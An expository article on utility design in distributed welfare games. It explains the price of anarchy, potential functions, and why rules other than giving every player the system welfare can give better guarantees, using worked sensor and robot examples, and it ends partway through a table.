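# Optimal utility design in welfare games: when giving every player the system welfare is not the best choice

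## Welfare games, equilibria and the price of anarchy

In a welfare game, several players, such as sensors, robots, delivery vehicles or network routers, each choose an action. A designer outside the game wants the system welfare to be high. This is a single number, written W(a), where a lists every player's action. The players choose their own actions, but the designer programs each one with a utility function, which assigns a score to every combination of actions. Each player looks for the action that scores highest given what the others are doing. Utility design is the study of which functions to program. It draws on game theory, approximation algorithms and distributed control, the engineering of systems that have no central controller.

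The identical-interest design, which gives every player the system welfare as its utility, is often not the best one available, even though it is the obvious choice. Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden (2018), in *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, showed that utilities that differ from the system objective can significantly improve the guarantees a designer can make about the outcome, which they call "non-intuitive". Stating this claim precisely requires a model of the game and a measure of how bad the players' outcome can be.

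### Resources, actions and welfare

Suppose that n sensors must decide which areas of a town to watch. Each area r is a resource with a value vᵣ ≥ 0. Sensor i has an action set Aᵢ, which lists the sets of areas it could watch. For example, one sensor may choose between two single areas, and another between a pair of small areas and one large one. The action sets can differ between sensors and need not follow any pattern.

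Write |a|ᵣ for the number of sensors that watch area r under the allocation a. The welfare is then

W(a) = Σᵣ vᵣ · w(|a|ᵣ).

The welfare basis function w gives the welfare w(j) that a resource of value 1 yields when j players choose it, with w(0) = 0 and the scale set so that w(1) = 1. A welfare game of this form is called a distributed welfare game. The formula assumes that welfare adds up over resources and that the welfare at each resource depends only on how many players choose it, not on who they are. The second assumption excludes some cases of interest. In vehicle-target assignment, a standard problem in this literature, vehicles choose targets to attack, and if their chances of success differ, it matters which vehicles attack a target. The problem fits the formula when all vehicles share one success probability p, because j vehicles then destroy a target with probability 1 − (1 −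 p)^j.

Most of the results below depend on the shape of w. Welfare is submodular if it has diminishing returns, meaning that each additional player on a resource adds no more than the one before: w(j+1) − w(j) ≤ w(j) − w(j−1). It is supermodular if the inequality is reversed, as when several robots together lift an object that one could barely move. Covering problems are the extreme submodular case, in which a resource counts once however many players choose it. Paccagnan and Marden (2018) derived guarantees specifically for these three classes.

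| Welfare | w(1) | w(2) | w(3) | w(4) | What a further player adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | nothing |
| Detection, p = 1/2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.875 | half as much as the one before |
| Linear | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | always the same |
| Quadratic, w(j) = j² | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | more than the one before |

The welfare functions in the first two rows are submodular and the one in the last row is supermodular; linear welfare is both. The detection row is the vehicle-target formula divided by p so that w(1) = 1. It applies equally well to sensors that each have a 50% chance of noticing an event in an area they watch.

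### The utility rule and pure Nash equilibrium

The designer's choice is the utility rule f. A player that chooses a resource of value 1, which j players have chosen in all, receives a credit of f(j). Its utility is the sum of its credits,

Uᵢ(a) = Σ vᵣ · f(|a|ᵣ), summed over the resources r in aᵢ.

A pure Nash equilibrium is a choice of actions from which no player can gain by changing its own action alone. "Pure" means that players choose definite actions instead of randomising.

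This example uses two sensors and the detection row of the table. Sensor 1 can watch the harbour (value 9) or the bridge (value 10). Sensor 2 can watch the bridge or the depot (value 6). The marginal-contribution rule, f(j) = w(j) − w(j−1), credits a sensor with exactly the welfare that its presence adds. Here, f(1) = 1 and f(2) = 0.5.

| Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Welfare | Utility of sensor 1 | Utility of sensor 2 |
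|---|---|---|---|---|
| harbour | bridge | 19 | 9 | 10 |
| harbour | depot | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| bridge | bridge | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| bridge | depot | 16 | 10 | 6 |

The first row is the best allocation, and it is an equilibrium because sensor 1's utility would fall from 9 to 5 if it moved to the bridge, and sensor 2's from 10 to 6 if it moved to the depot. The last row is also an equilibrium. Sensor 1 would drop from 10 to 9 by moving to the harbour, and sensor 2 from 6 to 5 by joining sensor 1 on the bridge. Both would have to move at once to reach the better allocation, since either one loses by moving alone.

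Games of this kind always have at least one pure Nash equilibrium, whatever f is, because they are congestion games, a class that Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1973. The proof uses a single function of the whole allocation, the potential:

φ(a) = Σᵣ vᵣ · [f(1) + f(2) + … + f(|a|ᵣ)].

When a player leaves a resource r that k players were using, φ falls by vᵣ · f(k), the credit the player gives up. When it joins a resource s that m others are using, φ rises by vₛ · f(m+1), the credit it now receives. Every move therefore changes φ by exactly the mover's gain. If players keep making improving moves, one at a time, φ keeps rising. Since there are finitely many allocations, the process must stop, and it can only stop at an equilibrium.

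*Distributed control and game design* (Paccagnan, 2018), a doctoral thesis that treats the model at length, notes that finding a pure equilibrium of a congestion game is in general as hard as a family of local-search problems with no known efficient algorithm. An equilibrium is easier to find when the action sets have structure. If each of the n players picks a single resource out of m, they reach an equilibrium after at most n²m best responses, where a best response is a switch to the player's highest-scoring action. Coarse correlated equilibria, a looser notion, are easy to compute in general, but they include more outcomes, so the worst one may have lower welfare.

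### The price of anarchy and its two conventions

The example has a good equilibrium and a poor one, and nothing in the rule determines which of them the sensors will find. The price of anarchy measures the damage if they find the poor one. For a single game G it is

PoA(G) = (highest welfare of any allocation) ÷ (welfare of the worst pure Nash equilibrium).

In the town above, this ratio is 19/16, or about 1.19. The price of stability is the same ratio with the best equilibrium in place of the worst, and here it is 1. A designer who must commit to a rule in advance needs a figure for a whole class of games, so the price of anarchy of a class is defined as the supremum of PoA(G) over all games G in the class. It is never below 1, and lower is better. Its reciprocal is the guarantee, meaning that every equilibrium of every game in the class attains at least that share of the optimal welfare.

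Many papers call that reciprocal the "price of anarchy". Paccagnan and colleagues do, so their figures lie between 0 and 1 and higher is better. Singh, Wesley and Brown (2025) do the same in *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks*, so they aim to maximise the price of anarchy rather than minimise it. Marden and Roughgarden, in *Generalized Efficiency Bounds In Distributed Resource Allocation*, put the optimum in the numerator, as here, and note that an efficiency guarantee of 50% is then a price of anarchy of 2. Taking the reciprocal converts between the conventions, so a value of 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.632 under the inverse convention becomes e/(e − 1) ≈ 1.58 here.

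When the designer wants to minimize a cost, the price of anarchy is usually defined as the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost, so it is again at least 1. In routing games with affine delays (a constant plus a term proportional to traffic), it is at most 5/2.

Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) argue in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* that the worst equilibrium is often the wrong thing to measure. For congestion games with costs, they proved that the pure equilibria which make the classical bounds tight are saddle points of the potential, so natural learning dynamics lead to them from almost no starting point. A bound determined by such an equilibrium is a poor guide to how learning players will typically fare. Other poor equilibria are stable, however. In the town above, each sensor strictly loses by leaving the poor equilibrium,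 and a small disturbance will not dislodge them. A bound that holds at every equilibrium is therefore useful to a designer who cannot foresee how the players will adjust or where they will start, provided that nobody treats it as a prediction of how they will fare.

The bound also has a computational use. Finding an allocation that maximizes W(a) is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all large instances in reasonable time. If the players reach an equilibrium quickly, their adjustments amount to an approximation algorithm for this problem, and the bound is its approximation ratio.

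### Why the designer may choose utilities, and why they need not add up

In mechanism design, the part of economics concerned with rules for auctions and similar institutions, the main difficulty is that participants know their own preferences and the designer does not. Marden and Roughgarden contrast this with utility design, where the players are programmable components and the designer defines their preferences. Utility design is difficult because the designer of a distributed system cannot allocate goods centrally or pick a favourable equilibrium from among several, as a mechanism designer usually can.

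Paccagnan stresses that game theory serves here as a set of tools for building distributed algorithms with certifiable performance, rather than as a model of how egoistic agents behave, which is its usual role. Engineers program the agents to be self-interested because this lets them apply existing learning procedures for games to whatever utilities they choose. Many of these procedures work without synchronisation and tolerate disturbances.

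It also follows that utilities need not add up to the welfare. Requiring them to do so, a condition called budget balance, makes sense when a scheme distributes real money or costs, as when partners divide a shop's takings. The utilities of sensors are only numbers in memory, so nobody has to fund them. Their absolute size has no effect on behaviour either, because multiplying f by 100 leaves every comparison between two actions, and therefore the equilibria, unchanged. Only the sizes of f(2), f(3) and so on relative to f(1) matter. However, f(1) must be positive, since otherwise players may have no reason to choose an unattended resource, and the price of anarchy is infinite.

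Requiring budget balance would leave nothing to design. If j players on a resource must together receive exactly w(j), and the rule treats them alike, then f(j) = w(j)/j. This is the equal-share rule, which in these games equals the Shapley value, a classical formula for dividing a joint product according to average contributions. Other rules distribute less or more than the welfare produced. In the detection case, two sensors on one area of value 1 produce a welfare of 1.5, but the marginal-contribution rule credits them with a total of 1. With quadratic welfare, the same rule credits two players with a total of 6 when they have produced 4. Neither mismatch is a defect in a rule for machines, though either would be absurd for partners sharing a shop's earnings.

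### What the players and the designer know

Two limits on information make this a real problem, and the first is on what the players know. Under the utilities defined above, a sensor needs to know only the values of the areas it can reach and how many other sensors are watching each one. Marden and Roughgarden observe that a vehicle whose utility is the system welfare W(a) must instead know the entire assignment to evaluate its utility. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) likewise points out that if each router is rewarded with the performance of the whole network, someone must supply it with the whole network's throughput at every step.

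Paccagnan gives several reasons for restricting attention to a single function f. Choosing f means choosing only n numbers, whereas a fully general utility function would need a value for every possible allocation, and the number of allocations grows exponentially with the size of the system. The restriction also makes the game a congestion game, so equilibria exist. Finally, he reports that giving different players different rules would not improve the best achievable guarantee.

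The second limit is that the designer knows only the basis function w and the number of players, or an upper bound on it, and not the areas, their values or the action sets. Paccagnan and colleagues argue that such details may be unreliable, or unavailable because of privacy or limited communication. Their designer commits to a utility rule for every welfare function that might occur before the actual problem arrives. Singh and colleagues assume the same, except that their designer also knows which players can observe which others.

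Without this second limit the problem would be trivial. A designer who knew the town and its best allocation could give sensor 1 one point for watching the harbour and nothing for anything else, and reward sensor 2 in the same way for watching the bridge. The only equilibrium would be the optimum, so the price of anarchy would be 1. But finding the best allocation means solving an NP-hard problem centrally, and a designer who had done that could assign the sensors directly.

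The requirements on a rule that must work in towns not yet seen can conflict, as the example illustrates. Raising f(2) from 0.5 to 0.75 while keeping f(1) = 1 gives the equal-share rule for this welfare. Sensor 2 now scores 7.5 by joining sensor 1 on the bridge and only 6 at the depot, so it moves to the bridge. Sensor 1 then scores 7.5 on the bridge and 9 at the harbour, so it moves to the harbour. This removes the poor equilibrium, and the town's price of anarchy falls to 1.

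A second town is identical except that sensor 1 cannot reach the harbour and must watch the bridge. Welfare is highest, at 16, when sensor 2 watches the depot. Sensor 2 does this if f(2) = 0.5, but if f(2) = 0.75 it joins sensor 1 at the bridge and welfare is 15.

No value of f(2) rules out the worse outcome in both towns. In the first town, f(2) must be above 0.6 so that sensor 2 will join an occupied bridge and push sensor 1 towards the harbour, but in the second it must be below 0.6. At exactly 0.6, sensor 2 is indifferent, and the worse outcome is an equilibrium in each town. Sensor 2 faces the same local situation in both towns, with one sensor on the bridge and none at the depot, but the right response depends on an option of sensor 1 that sensor 2 cannot see. The best the designer can do is choose the f that gives the best outcome in its worst-case town. This optimal rule is the utility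 rule with the lowest price of anarchy for a given w and number of players.

### Origins

The measure and the design problem have separate histories. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999), in *Worst-case equilibria*, proposed the ratio between the worst Nash equilibrium and the social optimum as a way to judge systems, such as the Internet, whose users act without coordination. They called it the coordination ratio. Computer scientists already used ratios to measure the loss from not knowing the future and from limited computing power, and this one was meant to measure the loss from not coordinating. Earlier research had compared the optimum with the best equilibrium, but they chose the worst because selecting a good equilibrium is already an implicit act of coordination. For users who share two identical links, with cost measured by the expected load on the busier one, they found a ratio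 of exactly 3/2. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (2009) recount in the journal version that "price of anarchy", which Papadimitriou had introduced in 2001, replaced the original name.

Utility design began at about the same time, in machine learning research at NASA. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2008), a survey that first appeared as a NASA technical report in 1999, considers large collections of learning agents and a "world utility" that measures the quality of their joint behaviour. Economists and biologists study what global behaviour arises from given local rules. Wolpert and Tumer described utility design as the inverse problem of finding local rules that produce a desired global behaviour. They contrasted the designer of a collective, who has no "organic" utility to work around, with an anti-trust regulator, who can only add incentives on top of what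 firms already want.

Their main proposal was the wonderful life utility, which is the world utility minus what it would be if the agent had never existed. In distributed welfare games, this is the marginal-contribution rule. In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001), Wolpert and Tumer reported experiments in which newer payoff functions of this family did better than the earlier ones, which had themselves beaten the identical-interest design (their "team game"). These experiments simulated learning agents and did not bound how bad an equilibrium could be.

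Such bounds came from algorithm theory. In 2002 Adrian Vetta defined valid utility games, in which welfare is submodular, each player's utility is at least its marginal contribution to welfare, and the utilities sum to no more than the welfare. If welfare also never falls when players add resources, the price of anarchy is at most 2.

Gürdal Arslan, Jason Marden and Jeff Shamma brought the two lines of research to control engineering in 2007 with their work on vehicle-target assignment. They treated the vehicles as self-interested decision makers. In their approach, the engineer first chooses utilities that are local to each vehicle yet aligned with the global objective, then chooses a negotiation procedure that leads the vehicles to an equilibrium. Paccagnan credits them with turning game theory from a way to describe interactions into a way to design control systems.

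Marden and Wierman named the model in *Distributed Welfare Games with Applications to Sensor Coverage* (conference version 2008, journal version 2013). Their version was more general than the one above because the welfare of a resource could depend on which players chose it, but more restrictive because utilities had to be nonnegative and sum to no more than the welfare. They asked whether an equilibrium exists under each rule and how efficient the equilibria are.

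A pure Nash equilibrium may not exist when a resource's welfare depends on which players choose it. In one example, two players each choose one of two resources and split the welfare equally if they choose the same one. The first resource yields 6 with player 1 alone, 4 with player 2 alone and 6 with both; the second yields 5, 1 and 10. If both are on the first resource, player 1 moves to the second (5 instead of 3). Player 2 follows (5 instead of 4), player 1 returns to the first (6 instead of 5), and player 2 follows again (3 instead of 1). This cycle passes through all four allocations, so none of them is an equilibrium. When welfare depends only on how many players choose each resource, the potential function rules out such cycles.

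Marden and Wierman showed that the price of anarchy can be arbitrarily large without assumptions on the welfare function, but that some rules keep it to at most 2 when the function is submodular. They took their candidate rules mostly from the literature on cost sharing, including equal shares, marginal contributions and the Shapley value. Marden and Roughgarden later found classes of games in which the Shapley value gives a better guarantee than marginal contributions, and left open whether it does so for every submodular welfare function.

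## What follows when every player's utility is the system welfare

Under the identical-interest design, Uᵢ(a) = W(a) for every player i, so no player can gain by harming the system. The design works for any welfare function, including one that doesn't add up over resources or that depends on which players choose a resource. In Marden and Wierman's two-player example, the players cycle endlessly through four allocations when they split each resource's welfare equally, but they stop at one allocation if each receives the total welfare instead. When both use the first resource, the total is 6. Player 1 moves to the second resource, which raises the total to 9, and player 2 follows, which raises it to 10. The total would fall to 7 if player 1 went back and to 9 if player 2 did, so both stay at this allocation, which is the best one.

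### The same equilibria as the marginal-contribution rule

The marginal-contribution rule gives player i the utility W(a) − W(∅, a₋ᵢ), where a₋ᵢ is the actions of everyone except player i and W(∅, a₋ᵢ) is the welfare when player i chooses nothing. *Distributed Resource Allocation through Utility Design* (Paccagnan and Marden, 2018) points out that in a distributed welfare game, the resources player i did not choose cancel out of this difference, which leaves the credits f(j) = w(j) − w(j−1).

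The proof that this rule has the same equilibria as the identical-interest design takes two lines. For any two actions x and y of player i,

[W(x, a₋ᵢ) − W(∅, a₋ᵢ)] − [W(y, a₋ᵢ) − W(∅, a₋ᵢ)] = W(x, a₋ᵢ) − W(y, a₋ᵢ).

Player i therefore gains the same amount by switching from y to x under both designs, so the allocations from which no player can gain by switching are also the same.

The proof works because player i has no influence on W(∅, a₋ᵢ). *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* (Tewolde, 2021) shows more generally that adding a term that depends only on the other players' actions, or multiplying a player's utility by a positive constant, leaves all best responses and Nash equilibria unchanged. No other transformation that acts on each payoff separately preserves the equilibria of every game. The subtracted term can also be the welfare that would result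 if player i took some fixed baseline action, as in *Are Multiagent Systems Resilient to Communication Failures?* (Brown, Borowski and Marden, 2017). This choice suits systems whose components cannot be switched off.

Players who take turns making best responses also make the same moves under either design, so they follow the same path to equilibrium. *Best Response Sequences and Tradeoffs in Submodular Resource Allocation Games* (2024) uses this fact to simplify its analysis. A designer can therefore get the behaviour of the identical-interest design without giving each sensor information about the whole assignment.

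The two designs do differ for players that learn by trial and error from the utility they receive. If a sensor's utility is the total welfare of a thousand sensors, it changes whenever any of the others changes its action, so the sensor can hardly tell which changes it caused. Machine learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and Piliouras and colleagues note that the wonderful life utility, which is the marginal-contribution rule, is widely used in that field to address it. Wolpert and Tumer found that agents did better with this utility than with the identical-interest design. The two designs have the same equilibria, so the cause must have been better learning.

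The price of anarchy is also the same for both, since the designer measures it with W and not with the players' utilities. But in games where the social cost is the sum of the players' costs, adding a constant to every cost changes the price of anarchy without changing anyone's behaviour, as Piliouras and colleagues stress.

### Every improving move raises welfare

A player's gain from a move equals the change in W, so W is itself a potential for the game. The formula for φ in the previous section confirms this for distributed welfare games. With marginal contributions, the sum f(1) + f(2) + … + f(k) becomes [w(1) − w(0)] + [w(2) − w(1)] + … + [w(k) − w(k−1)]. Everything cancels except w(k), so φ(a) = W(a).

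Players who make improving moves one at a time therefore reach an equilibrium, and welfare rises at every step. An operator who interrupts them early still gets an allocation at least as good as the one they started from. Other rules do not guarantee this. In the town with the harbour, the bridge and the depot, the equal-share rule led the sensors from a welfare of 16 to the optimum of 19, but they passed through an allocation with a welfare of 15 on the way.

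The best allocation is always an equilibrium, because any player who gained by deviating from it would raise W above its maximum. The price of stability is therefore 1 for every welfare function. Fujii (2025), in *The power of mediators*, credits this observation to Vetta, who made it for submodular welfare. This guarantee is an advantage over rules with a lower price of anarchy, under which the optimum may not be an equilibrium.

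The argument assumes that the players know what game they are in. Fujii studied submodular games in which each player has private information, such as its own location or schedule, and receives its marginal contribution to welfare. Even the best equilibrium can then fall short of the optimum. The price of stability is e/(e − 1) ≈ 1.58 if the players' private information is statistically independent, and it grows in proportion to √n if the information may be correlated. This optimum is hard to match because it may use everyone's information, while each player can use only its own.

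### An equilibrium is only a local optimum

Bad equilibria are still possible. At an equilibrium, no single player can raise welfare by changing its action, but two players changing together might. *Collaborative Decision-Making and the k-Strong Price of Anarchy in Common Interest Games* (Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues, 2023) represents the allocations of three players as the cells of a cube. An equilibrium is the best cell on the three lines that pass through it, but cells off those lines can be better by any amount. In larger systems, these lines cover only a tiny fraction of the allocations. With ten players and five actions each, there are 9,765,625 allocations, and the equilibrium condition compares a given allocation with only 40 of them.

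The poor equilibrium in the town cost the sensors only 3 of a possible 19, but the loss can be as large as one likes. Suppose that two robots can lift a crate only together, and that crate A is worth M > 1 and crate B is worth 1. Both robots receive the system welfare:

| | Robot 2 at crate A | Robot 2 at crate B |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 at crate A | M | 0 |
| Robot 1 at crate B | 0 | 1 |

Having both robots at crate B is an equilibrium, because the welfare drops from 1 to 0 if only one of them leaves. The optimal welfare is M, so the price of anarchy of this game is M. Since M can be any number above 1, the price of anarchy over all games with identical interests is infinite. The general bound that Ferguson and colleagues derive for such games gives a guarantee of zero when nothing is known about W, and this example shows that no better guarantee is possible.

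Each robot strictly loses by leaving crate B, so this bad equilibrium does not depend on ties, unlike the classical worst cases for congestion costs that Piliouras and colleagues criticised. If the robots start at random crates and a randomly chosen one makes a best response at each step, they end at crate B half the time, however large M is. When they start at different crates, the first robot to move joins the other, so where they end depends on which one moves first.

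Players can escape such traps if they sometimes make mistakes. In log-linear learning, one randomly chosen player at a time picks an action with probability proportional to e^(βU), where U is the utility the action would bring and β sets how strongly the player favours better actions. Brown and colleagues explain that when W is the potential and β is large enough, the players spend almost all their time at welfare-maximising allocations. This is perhaps the best argument for the identical-interest design, since under a rule with a different potential, the same procedure would maximise that potential instead of W.

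The weakness of log-linear learning is that it is slow. With β = 10, a robot at crate B leaves by mistake about once in 22,000 updates. The other robot follows about half the time, so the pair stays at crate B for about 44,000 updates on average. A smaller β shortens the wait but also makes the players abandon good allocations more often. Because maximising W is NP-hard, a designer should not expect any procedure of this kind to be fast in every game.

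### With diminishing returns, the loss is at most a factor of two

The crates have increasing returns, since the first robot adds nothing and the second adds everything. Diminishing returns rule out losses of this size. Vetta (2002) proved in *Nash Equilibria in Competitive Societies* that the price of anarchy is at most 2 in valid utility games whose welfare is submodular and monotone. Welfare is monotone if it never falls when players choose more resources. In a distributed welfare game, W has both properties if w never decreases and has diminishing returns.

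The proof for the identical-interest design compares an equilibrium a with an optimal allocation o. It also uses the combined allocation a ∪ o, where every player takes both its actions in a and o. This combination may not be in the players' action sets, but the welfare formula still defines its value, counting each player at most once on any resource.

1. No player i gains by switching from aᵢ to oᵢ, so W(a) ≥ W(oᵢ, a₋ᵢ). Subtracting W(∅, a₋ᵢ) from both sides and adding up over all players gives Σᵢ [W(a) − W(∅, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ Σᵢ [W(oᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − W(∅, a₋ᵢ)].
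2. The left side is at most W(a). To see this, let the players enter an empty system one after another and take their actions in a. The amounts of welfare they add on entry sum to W(a). By diminishing returns, each player adds at least as much on entry, when only some of the others are present, as it contributes once all of them are.
3. The right side is at least W(a ∪ o) − W(a). Start from a and let the players add their optimal actions one after another until they reach a ∪ o. The additions sum to W(a ∪ o) − W(a). Each oᵢ adds no more here than it does in step 1, where fewer actions are already in place.
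4. Since welfare is monotone, W(a ∪ o) ≥ W(o).

Together these steps give W(a) ≥ W(o) − W(a), and hence W(o) ≤ 2W(a).

The bound is not far from what can happen in a very small system. Take the same town, but let the harbour be worth 100, the bridge 101 and the depot 1, and let a second sensor in an area add nothing, as in a covering problem. With sensor 1 on the bridge and sensor 2 at the depot, welfare is 102. If sensor 1 moves to the harbour or sensor 2 moves to the bridge, it falls to 101, so this is an equilibrium. The best allocation, with sensor 1 at the harbour and sensor 2 on the bridge, is worth 201, and the ratio is 1.97. The quantities in the proof show where the original town, with its ratio of 1.19, has slack:

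| Quantity | Original town | Covering town |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium welfare, W(a) | 16 | 102 |
| Sum of the sensors' marginal contributions at a | 10 + 6 = 16 | 101 + 1 = 102 |
| Sum of what their optimal actions would add | 9 + 5 = 14 | 100 + 0 = 100 |
| W(a ∪ o) − W(a) | 30 − 16 = 14 | 202 − 102 = 100 |
| W(o) − W(a) | 19 − 16 = 3 | 201 − 102 = 99 |

In the original town, nearly all the slack comes from step 4, because the combined allocation is worth 30 and the optimum 19. In the covering town, the combined allocation is worth hardly more than the optimum. If the harbour and the bridge had equal values and the depot were worth nothing, the ratio would be exactly 2, but the equilibrium would depend on ties. With the values above, each sensor strictly loses by moving, and the ratio approaches 2 as the harbour and bridge values grow while the other differences stay the same.

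Vetta's theorem covers every valid utility game, not only those with marginal contributions. Identical-interest utilities do not qualify, because they sum to n · W(a) instead of at most W(a). The bound applies to them only because they have the same equilibria as the marginal-contribution rule. The equal-share rule qualifies when returns diminish, so its price of anarchy is also at most 2, and the theorem does not show whether it is better or worse than the marginal-contribution rule. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) proves that the worst-case bound for valid utility games stays at 2 when players weigh their own payoff against the total welfare, whatever weight they give to the total.

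A tighter bound holds when returns diminish only mildly. The curvature c of a submodular function is the largest fraction of the value it adds alone that an element can lose when all the others are already present. It is 0 for linear welfare and 1 for covering problems. *Performance Bounds for Nash Equilibria in Submodular Utility Systems with User Groups* (2016) restates Vetta's refined bound, under which the price of anarchy is at most 1 + c. The bound improves at step 4, because the equilibrium actions still add at least a fraction 1 − c of their value when combined with the optimal ones. For two sensors that each detect an event half the time, c is 1/2 and the bound is 1.5. For ten such sensors that can all reach one area, c is 0.998 and the bound is again close to 2, although the exact price of anarchy for this welfare function is lower.

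### Learning players, greedy algorithms and local search

The proof uses the equilibrium condition only in step 1, and only to compare each player's action with its action in the optimum. The remaining steps hold for any allocation a. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, calls a proof of this kind a smoothness argument. In his notation, a game is (λ, μ)-smooth if

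Σᵢ Uᵢ(oᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ λ · W(o) − μ · W(a) for all allocations a and o,

and if the utilities also sum to no more than the welfare, the price of anarchy is at most (1 + μ)/λ. Valid utility games with monotone welfare satisfy the inequality with λ = μ = 1, which gives 2.

Roughgarden proved that every such bound extends, without getting worse, to players who randomise, to correlated equilibria and to players who learn without regret. A player has no regret if, over a long run of play, its average utility is at least what it would have earned by always playing any one action against the same moves by the other players. When all players have no regret, average welfare is at least half the optimum, even if they never settle on one allocation. Simple learning procedures achieve no regret, even in games whose pure equilibria are hard to find. Fujii concludes that a malicious mediator who advises the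 players cannot push welfare below half the optimum as long as following the advice remains in their interest.

The factor of two was known in optimisation long before Vetta. In 1978 Marshall Fisher, George Nemhauser and Laurence Wolsey studied how to choose a set of elements that maximises a monotone submodular function under constraints such as "at most one element from each group". They showed that both a greedy algorithm and a local search reach at least half the optimum. If each group holds one player's possible actions, a local search that changes one action at a time stops exactly at the equilibria of the identical-interest design. The 2019 survey *Submodular Optimization Problems and Greedy Strategies* also treats Nash equilibria as the counterpart of greedy strategies, because similar techniques bound the performance of both.

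A greedy procedure guarantees at least half the optimal welfare after only n decisions. The players enter an empty system in any order, and each chooses once, taking the action that adds the most welfare given the choices already made. Each player adds at least what its optimal action would have added at that moment. By diminishing returns, this is at least what the optimal action would add on top of all the players' final choices. Summing over players again gives W(a) ≥ W(o) − W(a), which rearranges to W(a) ≥ W(o)/2. If the players then make best responses under the identical-interest design, welfare cannot fall, but in the worst case it barely rises. In the covering town, for example, if sensor 1 chooses first, it takes the bridge and sensor 2 takes the depot, and neither can then raise welfare by switching alone.

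## How a different utility removes bad equilibria

In the covering town, sensor 1 on the bridge (value 101) and sensor 2 at the depot (value 1) are stuck under the identical-interest design, because if either moves alone, welfare falls. Now suppose that two sensors on the same area each receive 2% of its value, instead of nothing, as under the marginal-contribution rule. Sensor 2 scores 1 at the depot but would score 2.02 on the bridge, so it joins sensor 1. Sensor 1's score on the bridge then drops from 101 to 2.02, so it moves to the harbour, where it scores 100. Welfare falls from 102 to 101 when sensor 2 moves, then rises to the optimum of 201 when sensor 1 moves.

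Players whose utility is W would never make the move from 102 to 101. But a credit for shared areas can also keep two sensors on one area when one of them would do more good elsewhere. The right size of the credit depends on how these two effects balance.

### Two players and one free number

In a two-player covering problem with f(1) = 1, the designer chooses only t = f(2). Setting t = 0 gives the marginal-contribution rule, which has the same equilibria as the identical-interest design. Setting t = 1/2 gives the equal-share rule, and setting t = 1 gives a player the full value of an area even when the other player also chooses it.

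The two small games below are an original example derived from the definitions. Each player has at most two actions. Paccagnan and colleagues show that such games are enough to find the worst case, because a game's price of anarchy stays the same if each player keeps only its action in the worst equilibrium and its action in the optimum.

In the exchange game, areas A and B are worth 1 each, and areas C and D are worth s each, with s between 0 and 1. Sensor 1 can watch either A alone or B and C together. Sensor 2 can watch either B alone or A and D together.

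| Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Welfare | Utility of sensor 1 | Utility of sensor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B and C | B | 1 + s | t + s | t |
| A | A and D | 1 + s | t | t + s |
| B and C | A and D | 2 + 2s | 1 + s | 1 + s |

The last row is the optimum. The first row is an equilibrium if neither sensor gains by moving alone. Sensor 1 scores 1 there and would score t + s by switching, t for sharing B and s for covering C alone. Sensor 2 faces the same comparison with A and D. The bad equilibrium therefore exists exactly when s ≤ 1 − t. The loss is greatest when s = 1 − t. Each sensor is then indifferent, and the optimal welfare, 2 + 2(1 − t), is 2 − t times the equilibrium welfare of 2. The result does not depend on this tie, because for any smaller s each sensor strictly loses by moving, and the ratio 1 + s approaches 2 − t as s approaches 1 − t.

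In the crowding game, area A is worth 1 and area E is worth s. Sensor 1 can watch only A, while sensor 2 can watch A or E. Welfare is 1 if both watch A and 1 + s if sensor 2 watches E. Only sensor 2 has a choice, and its utility is t if it watches A and s if it watches E, so both watching A is an equilibrium exactly when s ≤ t. The ratio of optimal welfare to welfare at this equilibrium is largest when s = t, where it equals 1 + t.

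Raising t therefore removes bad equilibria from exchange games and adds them to crowding games:

| t | Worst exchange game | Worst crowding game | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The two ratios are equal when 2 − t = 1 + t, which gives t = 1/2 and a price of anarchy of 3/2, compared with 2 for the identical-interest design. No other two-player covering game does worse. The exact formula that Paccagnan and colleagues prove for covering games reduces, for two players and t ≥ 0, to

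1 + max(2t − 1, 1 − t, t).

The last two terms come from the exchange game and the crowding game. The first term matters only when t is above 1, so that a sensor earns more on a shared area than alone. Two sensors may then crowd onto an area worth 1 even though each could cover a separate area worth t, which gives a ratio of 2t.

The equal-share rule is best for two players but not for larger systems. Suppose n sensors watch one area worth 1 and each receives 1/n. If n − 1 of them could each move to a separate area worth 1/n, they would gain nothing by doing so, and the ratio is 1 + (n − 1)/n, which is 3/2 for two sensors and approaches 2 as n grows. A rule for many players has to give less than an equal share on crowded areas, but not so little that exchanges fail again.

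### Climbing a different function

Every utility rule f in effect gives all players the same utility, a substitute welfare function. This substitute is the potential φ, which rises with every improving move. A resource of value 1 with k players adds F(k) = f(1) + f(2) + … + f(k) to φ, so φ has the same form as the welfare, with F in place of w. Since f(k) = F(k) − F(k − 1), f is the marginal-contribution rule for φ, and players who follow f make the same improving moves as they would if each had φ as its utility. The designer can also choose the substitute first, by picking any numbers F(1), F(2), … with F(1) > 0, and take their differences to get the rule.

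The allocations form a landscape in which the height of a point is its welfare W, and two points are neighbours if they differ in one player's action. Under the identical-interest design, players climb this landscape and may stop on a low peak. A different utility rule changes the heights but not which points are neighbours. The designer needs a rule that puts every peak at an allocation with high welfare. The heights may otherwise differ from W, and the highest peak need not be at the optimal allocation.

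The two games show how t = 1/2 changes the heights:

| Game | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | W | φ with t = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange, s = 0.6 | A | B | 2 | 2 |
| | B and C | B | 1.6 | 2.1 |
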